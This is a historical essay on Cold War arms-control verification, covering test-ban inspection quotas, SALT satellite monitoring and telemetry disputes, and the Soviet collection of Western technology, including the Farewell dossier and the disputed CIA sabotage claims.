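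In a second conversation, also in late October, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told the Soviet scientist Yevgeni Fedorov that if Moscow returned to its earlier position and accepted a few inspections, Washington could probably reduce its demand. According to Jacobson and Stein, Wiesner wanted to restart the talks and did not mean that three inspections would be enough. Soviet delegates later maintained that he had said two or three would open the way to a treaty. The Americans never denied this account of Wiesner's remarks, although they flatly denied the Soviet account of Dean's.

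Khrushchev later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had won over the Soviet Council of Ministers by assuring it that three inspections would secure a treaty. When Washington asked for more, he felt betrayed and did not think he could ask his colleagues for another concession. The story puts Khrushchev in a good light, but some American officials conceded that Moscow might have "honestly misunderstood".

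American openness made such a mistake easier. In July 1962 Dean told reporters at Geneva airport that control posts inside the Soviet Union might be unnecessary. The same day, according to another *Editorial Note* from the US State Department, his superiors reminded him that they had not decided to give up the posts or reduce the inspections. That September, American scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings between scientists of the two blocs, suggested that very few inspections would satisfy the West. In Geneva the following February, Senator Hubert Humphrey warned other delegations that the Senate would reject three inspections, but some understood him to say that it might accept fewer than eight. Moscow had plenty of evidence about American opinion but no reliable way to tell which of these people spoke for the president.

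### How much checking was enough

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied the talks in her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), and in a later book. As Daley summarizes her argument, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, so "adequate" verification is a political settlement. In Daley's view, the figures of three and seven inspections were both judgments of this kind.

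Seismology alone could not settle how many inspections a treaty needed. Suppose that 40 suspicious tremors occur in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random and always recognize a test site. Seven visits would then catch at least one test about 64 percent of the time, and three visits about 34 percent. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, though they might also miss evidence on the ground. Seismologists could estimate the number of tremors, but they could not tell Kennedy whether a one-in-three chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev, or how much five small tests would be worth to him.

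Dean and Foster argued that three inspections amounted to only one, since a government would have to keep a couple in reserve until the end of the year to deter late cheating. This was a sensible objection to three, but it did not show that seven were needed. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing to settle for six, and Wiesner thought five would provide enough security. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman who led his party's opposition to the talks, wanted to go back to twenty. All of them could draw on the same research. The American request at least fell as the estimates improved, whereas the Soviet offer was about the same in December 1962 as in July 1960.

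In a Geneva hotel room in August 1962, Kuznetsov told Dean and Wiesner that inspection was an entirely political problem and implied that some events would remain unidentified each year. The Americans said they did not need certainty, only a small chance to sample the doubtful cases. Wiesner offered to send scientists to Moscow to discuss sampling with Soviet statisticians. Kuznetsov declined, saying this could have no bearing on a political decision, according to the US State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*.

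In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried to get around the dispute over the annual number of inspections. Their joint letter to Khrushchev, reproduced in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), suggested a quota covering several years, which either side could draw on more flexibly. The letter gave no number, but a press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the proposal at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. A compromise on the number might not have been enough, however, because Moscow had still not agreed on how an inspection would work, and Jacobson and Stein doubt that it was ever fully willing to accept one.

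### A ban without inspectors

The Western powers had proposed a way out of the dispute in August 1962, when they submitted two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning all but underground tests. Foster had told a Senate subcommittee that the narrower ban needed no access to Soviet territory. He said instruments outside the country could detect all but small tests in the atmosphere, and underwater tests were also reasonably easy to detect. Some tests in space would be harder to spot, but inspection inside the Soviet Union would help only modestly. The Soviet Union had refused to sign such a treaty without an unpoliced halt to underground testing as well, but it dropped this condition in July 1963.

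The three powers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left each government to monitor the others with its own equipment. By then Washington believed it could detect underground explosions from outside the Soviet Union as well as it had expected in 1958 to detect them from stations inside, but it still would not accept a complete ban without on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept testing underground, and over the next few years the United States tested almost ten times as often. American scientists did not set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site until 1986, two years before the two governments jointly measured explosions at each other's sites.

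## Soviet use of American data in SALT and the acceptance of satellite monitoring

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to monitor missile limits as they had monitored the test ban, with their own instruments. The talks produced a treaty on missile defenses and a temporary freeze on missile launchers in May 1972, together called SALT I, and a longer treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. For most of that decade, the two delegations bargained over Soviet forces using figures the Americans supplied.

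According to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout the talks, the Soviet side never volunteered a figure for its own nuclear arms. It waited for the Americans to offer one and then agreed or disagreed, sometimes adding or subtracting a little, but "all the numbers were American", and so were the names of the weapons. Dobrynin was speaking in May 1994, when former officials from both sides met on the Georgia coast to discuss the Carter years. Savranskaya and Welch's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* contains the transcript.

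### What Soviet diplomats did not know

Early in the talks, Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, became confused at a formal session about which was larger, the American Minuteman missile or the Soviet SS-9. The SS-9 was much larger. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, interrupted to correct him. Ogarkov then urged a high-ranking American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet military hardware, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

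*Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974) opens with this story. The article discusses *Cold Dawn*, John Newhouse's 1973 history of SALT, which is probably where the story first reached a wide public. Allison does not name the American delegate, so the anecdote is secondhand, but Dobrynin's testimony twenty years later makes it easy to believe.

Dobrynin told the conference that the Foreign Ministry knew almost nothing about Soviet military planning and that its diplomats learned what they knew about nuclear war from American sources. A fuller copy of his remarks at the National Security Archive gives examples. Soviet names for missiles and aircraft were secret, so he used Western names in his telegrams to Moscow. He wrote "Backfire" for a Soviet bomber that became one of the most disputed weapons in the talks, and the only picture of it he ever saw was in an American magazine.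 He once asked Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko why the negotiators could not visit a factory or an airfield to see the bombers they were discussing. This was impossible because the planes were top secret. Friends in the military sometimes told him what he needed to know but asked him not to name them.

Dobrynin admitted that he was exaggerating a little, and said that diplomats, officers and KGB men worked closely together in the delegation at Geneva, where most of the later talks took place. Two retired generals at the conference, Nikolai Detinov and Viktor Starodubov, gave a more orderly account of Soviet planning than the former diplomats did, and Dobrynin thought the truth lay between the two. But nobody at the conference seems to have disputed that the Soviet military withheld information from its own country's diplomats.

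American officials worried about the information they were giving away. William Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation, told a Senate subcommittee in July 1972 that the talks had been less a dialogue than "a U.S. monologue". He warned that private conversations with Soviet delegates risked becoming a one-way flow of information to Moscow. He testified in closed session, but the Pentagon cleared the transcript with a few deletions, and the government published it as the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973). Soviet readers could then study his account of American weaknesses in negotiating, including a habit of moving quickly from one position to another.

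When American delegates read out their count of Soviet missiles, they also showed Soviet officers how much American intelligence could see. The Soviet delegates could correct errors or let them stand, as it suited them. But secrecy also hampered Moscow's own diplomats. Dobrynin and Gromyko could not judge which technical points mattered, so they had to rely on the generals' judgment. By Dobrynin's account, Soviet diplomats often just repeated the same answers.

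### Satellites in place of inspectors

American officials could negotiate without Soviet figures because they had satellite photographs. By the late 1960s, the reconnaissance satellites that had ended the missile-gap scare covered the Soviet Union so thoroughly that analysts stated flatly in a 1968 intelligence report that no new intercontinental missile complexes had appeared there in the past year. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the analysts reasoned that the satellites would have photographed any new complex.

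Both governments kept their satellites secret. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American ones, did not want any official to admit that they existed, but Congress and the public could hardly trust a treaty without knowing how the government would check compliance. In May 1969 the head of NASA proposed building a separate, openly acknowledged satellite just for verification. The administration turned this down, and the negotiators settled on the phrase "national technical means of verification", which covered satellites without mentioning them.

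The first paragraph of Article XII of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses provides that each side will check compliance with its own technical means, used in line with "generally recognized principles of international law". The freeze on missile launchers included terms matching Article XII. These terms allowed monitoring by satellites in orbit and by ships and radars outside the other country's borders, but did not allow U-2 flights over Soviet territory.

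The treaty's next paragraph forbids either side from interfering with the other's technical means. Shooting down a satellite or blinding its cameras would therefore break the treaty, even if the satellite was photographing secret bases.

The last paragraph bans deliberate concealment that impedes verification. A government could not, for example, cover new missile silos to hide them from satellites. But neither side had to change its existing construction, assembly or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

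The two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to handle complaints. Either side could raise doubts there about the other's compliance, and each could volunteer information to settle them. The commission had no inspectors and could not rule on who was right.

The Soviet Union accepted these terms partly because it had its own satellites. American officials noted in late 1970 that the Soviet delegation wanted to protect them. The arrangement also kept foreign inspectors off Soviet territory.

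The monitoring rules were the same for both sides, but the United States gained more from them because it had few open Soviet sources. The ban on concealment also constrained the Soviet government more, because secrecy was routine there.

Even so, some American officials wanted firmer legal protection. They had planned to state for the record that current monitoring practices could continue unchanged, and the Soviet delegation had agreed not to respond. In February 1972 the Soviets said they would instead respond that Article XII was adequate by itself. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, recorded the worry that, without the American statement, the Soviets might someday challenge the satellites or the American listening posts in other countries.

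### What a camera could count

Satellites worked well for counting large things that took a long time to build. Digging a missile silo, a deep hole lined with concrete, takes heavy equipment and many months. Missile submarines come out of a few known shipyards. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, researchers at Ohio State University, wrote in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) that the newest American satellites could make out objects between six inches and a foot across from a hundred miles up, in good conditions. Infrared sensors worked at night and could help expose camouflage.

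SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, gives the limits on land-based intercontinental missiles as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The agreement contained neither number and only stopped both sides from starting to build new launchers, so the Soviet total came from an American count.

In the 1970s both countries were fitting missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that separate in flight and go to different targets. Satellite cameras could not see inside a missile's nose, so a silo looked much the same from above whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. SALT I therefore did not limit the number of warheads. In 1969 American officials had considered banning MIRV tests instead, since tests were visible. But American spy satellites dropped film capsules from orbit, as many as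 four from each of the new HEXAGON satellites, and the NRO could not find a definition that would reliably distinguish a capsule from a warhead.

In October 1969, John Meceda, an Air Force captain at the NRO, reported another difficulty. He wrote that a test ban would stop the United States from testing, because Congress would not pay for secret tests, but that the Soviet Union faced no such obstacle. The Heritage Foundation made the same claim about enforcement publicly 18 years later.

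SALT II used counting rules for warheads. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as holding a MIRVed missile, whatever was in it. The American Presidency Project's text of the treaty, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, also limits each existing type of land-based missile to the largest number of warheads it had carried in a test, which was ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, and six for the SS-19. Both rules relied on flight tests, which the other side could watch, rather than on what was inside a silo.

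The Soviet Union agreed to count all its missiles near the Ukrainian towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as MIRVed, because the silos for missiles with and without MIRVs looked alike. Although it was secretive about its aircraft, it also agreed to alter 31 tankers, which had the same airframe as one of its bombers, so that American photographs would show that they could not drop bombs.

Satellites could not show how many spare missiles a country kept in warehouses. The treaty limited launchers and banned the storage of extra missiles at launch sites, along with equipment for reloading silos quickly, but it set no ceiling on a country's total stock. Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator from New Hampshire who opposed the treaty, thought the Soviet Union had more than 1,300 old intercontinental missiles in storage. Humphrey (1980), in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*,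 counted them among the weapons that could reach the United States without appearing in any SALT total. Without a silo, such a missile would be slow to prepare and easy to destroy, so it was worth much less than one on alert.

### Coded signals from missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios data, called telemetry, to its engineers about how its parts are working. American stations on the edges of the Soviet Union intercepted Soviet telemetry, as did ships, aircraft and later satellites. Readings such as fuel flow helped analysts work out a missile's range, launch weight and throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. SALT II was going to limit these weights, which analysts could estimate only roughly from photographs.

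According to Humphrey, the Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry on a large scale in 1974. The 1972 agreements did not mention telemetry, but Washington argued that their ban on deliberate concealment covered encrypted test data. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that Washington wanted the new treaty to explicitly ban encryption of this data. Moscow could answer that every military encrypts its communications and that it had no obligation to share its engineering data.

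The dispute became critical in December 1978, when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met Gromyko in Geneva to finish the treaty. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance reported telling Gromyko that the Soviet encryption practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the wording Moscow preferred. Gromyko did not contradict him and promised to recommend a modified text to the Politburo. Carter wrote on the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time." During Vance's SALT talks that month, the Soviet Union tested an SS-18 and encrypted the data, according to a press report, *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*.

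The final treaty allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification of the treaty's terms. This principle was sensible but would be hard to apply, because the side running the test decided what to encrypt and the other could complain only about signals it needed and could no longer read. To make a convincing complaint, American officials would have had to reveal which signals they had been using, and Soviet engineers would then have known what to hide next. A general promise not to conceal information avoids this problem only until someone has to prove a breach.

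Soviet intelligence may already have known some of the answers. Humphrey wrote that Soviet espionage, perhaps before 1974, had compromised Rhyolite, an American satellite that intercepted telemetry. He suggested that this had contributed to the Soviet decision to encrypt telemetry, but offered no direct evidence.

The United States then lost its listening posts in Iran during the revolution in early 1979. Milburn and Watman argued that checking a treaty takes less information than planning a defense against the same missiles, and that radars in Alaska and the Pacific, along with ships and satellites, could supply most of what SALT required. Their argument is good for detecting a new missile or counting its warheads, but weaker for measuring the precise weights that the treaty also limited, because the stations in Iran and Turkey could follow a missile from the Soviet test sites early in its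 flight.

### How big was the SS-19?

American officials cared about missile weight because a missile with more throw-weight can carry more or larger warheads. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, feared that a few hundred large, accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. But in 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought such an attack extremely unlikely, and the Air Force, which operated the Minuteman, considered the danger grossly exaggerated, according to the Department of Defense history.

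SALT I barred both sides from converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones. But the Soviet delegation refused to define a heavy missile, and the Americans settled for stating their own definition, which did not bind Moscow. The Soviet Union then began replacing the SS-11, a light missile, with the much larger SS-19.

By Humphrey's account, the SS-19 first flew in early 1973, but American intelligence could not estimate its size and throw-weight confidently enough to raise the matter until early 1975. Moscow insisted that the missile was light, and Washington gave way. Humphrey called the deployment an obvious circumvention of SALT I. It did defeat the American aim in the agreement, but Moscow had never accepted the definition of a heavy missile that it was accused of violating.

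SALT II ended the argument by defining a heavy missile as any with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the SS-19, which it identified as the heaviest existing light missile. However, the treaty did not give the SS-19's weight. Humphrey complained that the two governments had not agreed on a figure, so American analysts would have to compare any new Soviet missile with their own estimate of the SS-19.

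Each side could also introduce only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. An existing missile counted as a new type if its number of stages or type of fuel changed, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5 percent. Humphrey pointed out that American estimates of the volume of Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent, and asked how anyone could then verify a 5 percent change.

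His comparison was slightly off because the treaty had no 5 percent limit on volume, which increases faster than length or width. A missile that is 5 percent longer and 5 percent wider than its predecessor has about 16 percent more volume (1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.158). An analyst who can measure volume to within 10 percent has a fair chance of noticing that difference. SALT negotiators had already seen the same effect with silos. In Savranskaya and Welch's transcript, an American participant recalls that 5 percent in dimension had turned out to be 15 percent in volume. SALT II capped the growth of a silo's volume directly, at 32 percent.

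Humphrey had a point about weight, though. If two missiles use similar fuel and construction, their weights differ roughly in proportion to their volumes, so a 10 percent uncertainty in volume means a similar uncertainty in weight. Suppose analysts estimated a missile's weight at 100 tons, with a possible range of 90 to 110. A replacement that weighed 8 percent more than the original would break the rule, but an estimate of 108 tons would still fall within the original's range. Some of the error would probably be the same for both missiles, since the analysts would use the same instruments and assumptions, so they could compare the two weights more accurately than they could estimate either one. Moscow was encrypting the telemetry, which was the best means of reducing the uncertainty further.

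Under the 5 percent rule, the United States would therefore detect a large change but might miss a small one. An 8 percent increase in launch-weight would hardly have altered the balance between two countries with more than 2,000 launchers and bombers each. But when one side cannot measure compliance with a limit, accusations can arise that neither side can settle. According to the US State Department, Vance called limits on new types one of the most important unresolved issues in July 1978. The Americans had pressed for these limits, but they sought more precision than their own instruments could support.

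### The first official Soviet figures

Along with SALT II, the two governments signed a memorandum giving the number of strategic weapons each had on 1 November 1978 (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists 1979). It was the first time the Soviet Union had officially stated how many weapons it had in each category. Dobrynin's claim that the Soviet side never mentioned a figure does not account for this memorandum.

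| Weapons on 1 November 1978 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 576 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 |

The totals are sums of the launcher and bomber figures. The treaty would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250 during 1981, requiring the Soviet Union to cut 254 and the United States 34.

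Each side also declared the strategic arms it had on the day of signing, 18 June 1979. The Soviet Union reported 608 land-based launchers for MIRVed missiles, 32 more than in November, and 144 on submarines, 16 more. The treaty required the two governments to maintain the agreed figures in the Standing Consultative Commission.

Washington probably learned little from the totals, because it had been counting Soviet silos and submarines for years. The totals were valuable because Moscow had signed them. If a satellite later found an extra silo, American officials could compare the photograph with a Soviet declaration as well as with their own estimate. The exchange also gave the delegations a common vocabulary, since the treaty listed each side's names for the main weapons. The SS-19, for instance, appeared as the Soviet RS-18.

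Semenov reportedly told the Americans that agreeing to exchange such data had repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The original source of the remark has not been found, and the signed memorandum is better evidence of the change. The change was limited, because Moscow did not disclose where its missiles were and let nobody in to check the numbers.

### Whether the arrangement favored Moscow

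In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, a critic of SALT who represented the Joint Chiefs at the SALT II talks, lists the American concessions. The Soviet Union could keep its heavy missiles while the United States could have none, and the Backfire bomber did not count toward the Soviet total. Carter accepted Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's assurance that his country would build no more than 30 Backfires a year. These complaints were more about the treaty's terms than about verification, though a promise about a factory's output is harder to check than a number of silos.

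Humphrey also criticized verification itself, writing that American intelligence had undercounted both land-based and submarine missiles during SALT I. Three disputes over compliance had taken two and a half, three and seven years to resolve, and he maintained that every significant dispute had ended with the United States accepting what the Soviets had done. He cited a congressional committee's finding that American officials had withheld intelligence about possible violations from colleagues who needed it, in one case for almost six months.

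Much of this evidence concerns what Washington did with its information. Humphrey acknowledged that the most serious problems lay in analysis and enforcement rather than in collection. If officials held back a report for six months, the satellites had already collected the information in it. The critics had better evidence that an American administration defending a treaty would be slow to accuse Moscow than that Moscow could hide a large force.

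Milburn and Watman defended the arrangement by arguing that verification had to make timely discovery likely enough to deter a violation that mattered, not catch every small breach. A secret new weapon would have to go undetected through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if American intelligence had only an even chance of noticing it at each stage, the chance of its escaping all four would be about 6 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). They thought the real odds of detection were much better.

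The calculation treats the four stages as independent, but a government that hides a program well at one stage will probably hide it well at the next. An old missile brought out of storage would also skip development and testing, leaving only two stages at which it could be detected and, on the same assumption, a 25 percent chance of escaping detection. The argument is still persuasive for a large new force of silos or submarines, because a government would have to hide so many people and so much material for years.

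During SALT I, the NRO officers who ran the satellites were more cautious than the treaty's public defenders, and they repeatedly tried to temper the optimism of the officials drafting American positions. According to The Space Review, Major General Lew Allen, who oversaw several of the agency's satellite programs, warned in 1972 that it would be very difficult to identify a missile-defense interceptor disguised as an ordinary antiaircraft missile. Antiaircraft missiles often flew without transmitting any telemetry, so the United States would have no grounds to complain if telemetry was missing.

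Even with satellite monitoring, the American need to win Senate approval still gave Moscow an advantage. According to Dobrynin, Brezhnev took little personal interest in verification or ratification. By the autumn of 1978, the Soviet leadership suspected that the Americans were using the Senate as an excuse to extract concessions. As an example, Dobrynin cited an American request before the summit about reconnaissance flights along the Soviet-Turkish border, which Moscow refused. The American delegation did need reassurance, but Soviet officials had trouble telling that need from a bargaining tactic.

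On the numbers that both treaties mainly limited, the defenders had the better argument, and the United States got more useful information from the arrangement than the Soviet Union did. The critics were right that weights were hard to measure, that encryption made measuring them harder, and that Washington was slow to press its complaints.

The Senate never voted on SALT II. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked it to postpone the debate but said the United States would observe the treaty's terms anyway. Humphrey objected that the Soviet government had twice disavowed any similar obligation, and reported that in January 1980 it had tested a new submarine missile with more than 70 percent of the telemetry encrypted. In May 1986, President Reagan announced that the Soviet Union had not kept its political commitment to SALT and that American forces would no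 longer follow the SALT limits, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). He added that he did not expect the number of American strategic weapons to grow appreciably.

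## Soviet collection of Western technical literature and equipment

Soviet weapons designers worked from American documents and machines, just as Soviet diplomats at the SALT talks relied on American figures. The designers got this material through technology collection, a state's organized gathering of foreign technical knowledge from publications, trade, exchanges and espionage. A defector from the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, told Time in the mid-1980s that spies no longer needed to find out how Western forces were organized, because reference books and magazines published that information, and that the GRU's first priority was now American technology.

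*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) is the fullest public account of the program. Its figures come largely from internal Soviet documents, and the U.S. government published the figures to build support for export controls.

### From a designer's request to a collector's order

Collection began in the design bureaus that developed weapons and equipment for twelve Soviet industries. A bureau that wanted a foreign document, part or machine sent a request to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), a small group of defense ministers and top executives that oversaw all Soviet weapons development. The commission turned the requests into a list of "requirements". An entry could give the item, its priority, the Western company that had it and the most the collectors could spend.

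In the late 1970s, three ministries requested components for a cruise missile's computer memory. The VPK gave the request its top priority code, allowed 170,000 rubles and assigned it to the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service. It approved more than 200,000 rubles, or about $560,000, for research documents on American missile defense. In all, it set aside about half a billion rubles a year.

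The KGB's Directorate T handled science and technology. It had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad in units called Line X, where they typically posed as science attachés or trade officials. The GRU had some 1,500 officers abroad, and all of them collected technical information as part of their work. The VPK also gave orders to East European intelligence services, the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences and two state committees.

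One of these, the State Committee for Science and Technology, processed what came in and monitored how the defense industries used it. The ministries then assessed how much time and money each acquisition had saved. The VPK combined their assessments in an annual report for the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, and the collectors received copies.

A second program bought machinery in quantity for Soviet production lines, often illegally. It relied heavily on Western middlemen such as Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 firms. In late 1983 he tried to ship advanced American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden. Customs officers recovered seven of the fifteen containers, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984).

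### What the collectors could get legally

Soviet collectors took what they could from open sources and used illegal purchases or espionage for the rest. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982), which drew on classified briefings, estimated that perhaps 100,000 people sifted and distributed unclassified foreign material.

Much of this material came from the American government. The National Technical Information Service, a Commerce Department office, distributed reports on government-sponsored research, including reports on the design and testing of the F-15 fighter and the B-52 bomber. NASA's documents and contractor studies were the best unclassified source on aerospace, and Soviet engineers used them to develop a space shuttle much like the American one. Soviet aircraft designers ordered plans of the C-5, a large American military transport, and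 received them within a few months.

The VPK also identified at least 35 scientific conferences worldwide as likely sources. Soviet evaluators credited information from several of them with saving about 100 man-years of work, a modest amount for a program of this size.

Exchanges gave Soviet scientists longer access. The two countries exchanged people on equal terms but wanted to learn different things. In one program for graduate students and young faculty, 90 percent of the Soviet participants worked in science or engineering, while 80 to 90 percent of the Americans worked in the social sciences or humanities, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

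During the détente of the 1970s, the Soviet Union also used official delegations to collect Western technology. Weiss's *Duping the Soviets* describes a group of senior Soviet computer and electronics managers who got visas to visit a watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object. The late request was legal, and Weiss, who worked on technology policy for the National Security Council, thought Line X had studied the American regulations and learned how to use them.

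### What the 1985 figures show

The table gives the Pentagon paper's main figures for the VPK program. They cover the late 1970s and early 1980s unless otherwise noted.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Soviet military research projects benefiting each year, late 1970s | over 4,000 |
| Soviet military research projects benefiting each year, early 1980s | over 5,000 |
| Requirements issued each year, early 1980s | more than 3,500 |
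| Requirements filled each year, wholly or partly | about one-third |
| Documents obtained each year | about 100,000 |
| Pieces of equipment obtained each year | 6,000–10,000 |
| Share of documents that were unclassified | about 90% |
| Share of filled requirements credited to the KGB, GRU and East European services | 60–70% |
| Those services' share of the most significant acquisitions | about 90% |

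Spies and smugglers supplied most of what Soviet engineers valued, although most of the documents came from open sources. Soviet military research projects used about a fifth of the documents and half of the equipment. Soviet evaluators rated 5 to 10 percent of the filled requirements as most significant, and about 70 percent of the items in that group were probably under some form of Western control. The National Academies' later study *Balancing the National Interest* applied the 70 percent to everything the Soviets acquired, which makes export controls look more relevant to Soviet acquisitions as a whole than the Pentagon's figures justify.

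The benefits to Soviet projects also varied widely. Each year, Western material changed the technical approach of about a hundred projects, shortened or eliminated stages of more than a thousand, and raised what the Soviets called the technical level of several thousand others. In the most striking case, Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved five years and 35 million rubles in developing radars that could spot low-flying aircraft from above. In 1977, the Carter administration had cited Soviet progress on such radars to explain why it would not build the B-1 bomber. Weisskopf (1985), in *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S.*, pointed out that Soviet technicians had been adapting American designs at the time.

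The savings figures may be inflated, because the ministries reported them to the commission that paid for the collecting and so had reason to make the results look good. The Pentagon paper says that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but it considers these estimates conservative. The estimates total 1.4 billion rubles in research costs saved from 1976 to 1980. The VPK's fund would have held about 2.5 billion rubles over five years, although it probably spent much less, since most requests went unfilled each year.

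American officials had told Congress that stolen and purchased technology had saved Moscow far more than $100 billion in military research and development. At the Pentagon paper's exchange rate for research, 1.4 billion rubles is about $2.2 billion. That figure covers only five years and excludes capital costs, but these omissions would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

The U.S. government wanted the 1985 paper to reach a wide audience. On the day of its release, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent copies to the Heritage Foundation and a Senate aide, among others. He wrote in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) that thousands more would go to defense contractors and foreign governments. The paper did not name the organization that prepared it, but Gates hinted that the recipients might recognize the style.

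Soviet engineers closely copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor and kept part of its number in the name of their version, the KR580IK80A. Anyone who had both chips could compare them, so this evidence did not depend on Soviet records or American publicity.

### Colonel Vetrov's documents

In the 1970s, American officials had little idea that the program existed in this form. Weiss and a few colleagues suspected a central plan, but the officials who set intelligence priorities told them there was no evidence and there were no sources.

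The evidence came from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the material Directorate T collected. In the spring of 1981 he began giving documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He passed on about 4,000 pages, according to Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024). Vetrov seems to have acted out of frustration with the Soviet system and perhaps a personal grudge, though Weiss describes his motives as ideological.

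President François Mitterrand told Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981 at a summit in Ottawa. Vetrov's documents listed the program's goals, results and unfilled requirements, and the names of more than 200 Line X officers. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Weiss writes that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. In early 1982, Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park. Soviet investigators then discovered his spying. He was already dead when the Pentagon published figures from his documents.

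Central control made the Soviet program efficient but also easy to expose. The VPK had gathered requests, budgets and results from twelve industries, so one well-placed evaluator, Vetrov, could reveal how the whole system worked. The West was lucky to have him as a source, and without him it might have gone on collecting anecdotes about visiting delegations. His leak did not make the Soviet Union more open to its own citizens, whereas a leak to an American newspaper might have had that effect in the United States.

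### The sabotage story

Vetrov's leak is strongly supported, but the evidence for what the CIA did with it is weaker. Weiss says that in January 1982 he proposed to William Casey, the CIA director, that the agency supply Line X with items on its shopping list, altered so that they would pass inspection and later fail. He says the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried out the plan, and that faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory.

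The CIA has made this account public, and Weiss helped start the operation, so there is good reason to believe it took place. How much damage it did is harder to establish, since Weiss gives no Soviet evidence. He also calls the Soviet space shuttle a rejected NASA design, apparently as an example of the deception's success. But according to the Pentagon paper, the shuttle documents saved Soviet industry years of research.

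The claim that altered software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, who had served with the National Security Council under Reagan (The Moscow Times, *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*). Weiss does not mention an explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982, agreed that a pipeline had exploded that year but blamed poor construction and called the American version "rubbish" (The Moscow Times, *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*). The security writer Bruce Schneier was unsure whether the explosion had happened (Schneier (2020), *Story of Gus Weiss*). Pchelintsev had an interest in denying that the CIA had fooled the KGB, but a memoir published 22 years after the event is not enough to establish Reed's story.

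### Whether to restrict open research

One way to limit how much Soviet engineers learned from American publications was to publish less. The Reagan administration proposed tightening export controls and pressing universities to reduce Soviet access to their research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Frank Carlucci, the deputy defense secretary, complained that scientific exchanges had mostly "not been reciprocal". The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *High Tech Heist* reported that officials kept some Communist scientists out of scientific meetings, which provoked strong protests.

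The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the transfer of American technology to the Soviet Union. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel, and its 1982 study became known as the Corson report. The panel heard secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It accepted that the Soviet Union had gained a great deal of useful military technology from the United States, but concluded that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. None of the agencies could point to specific damage to national security from an academic source.

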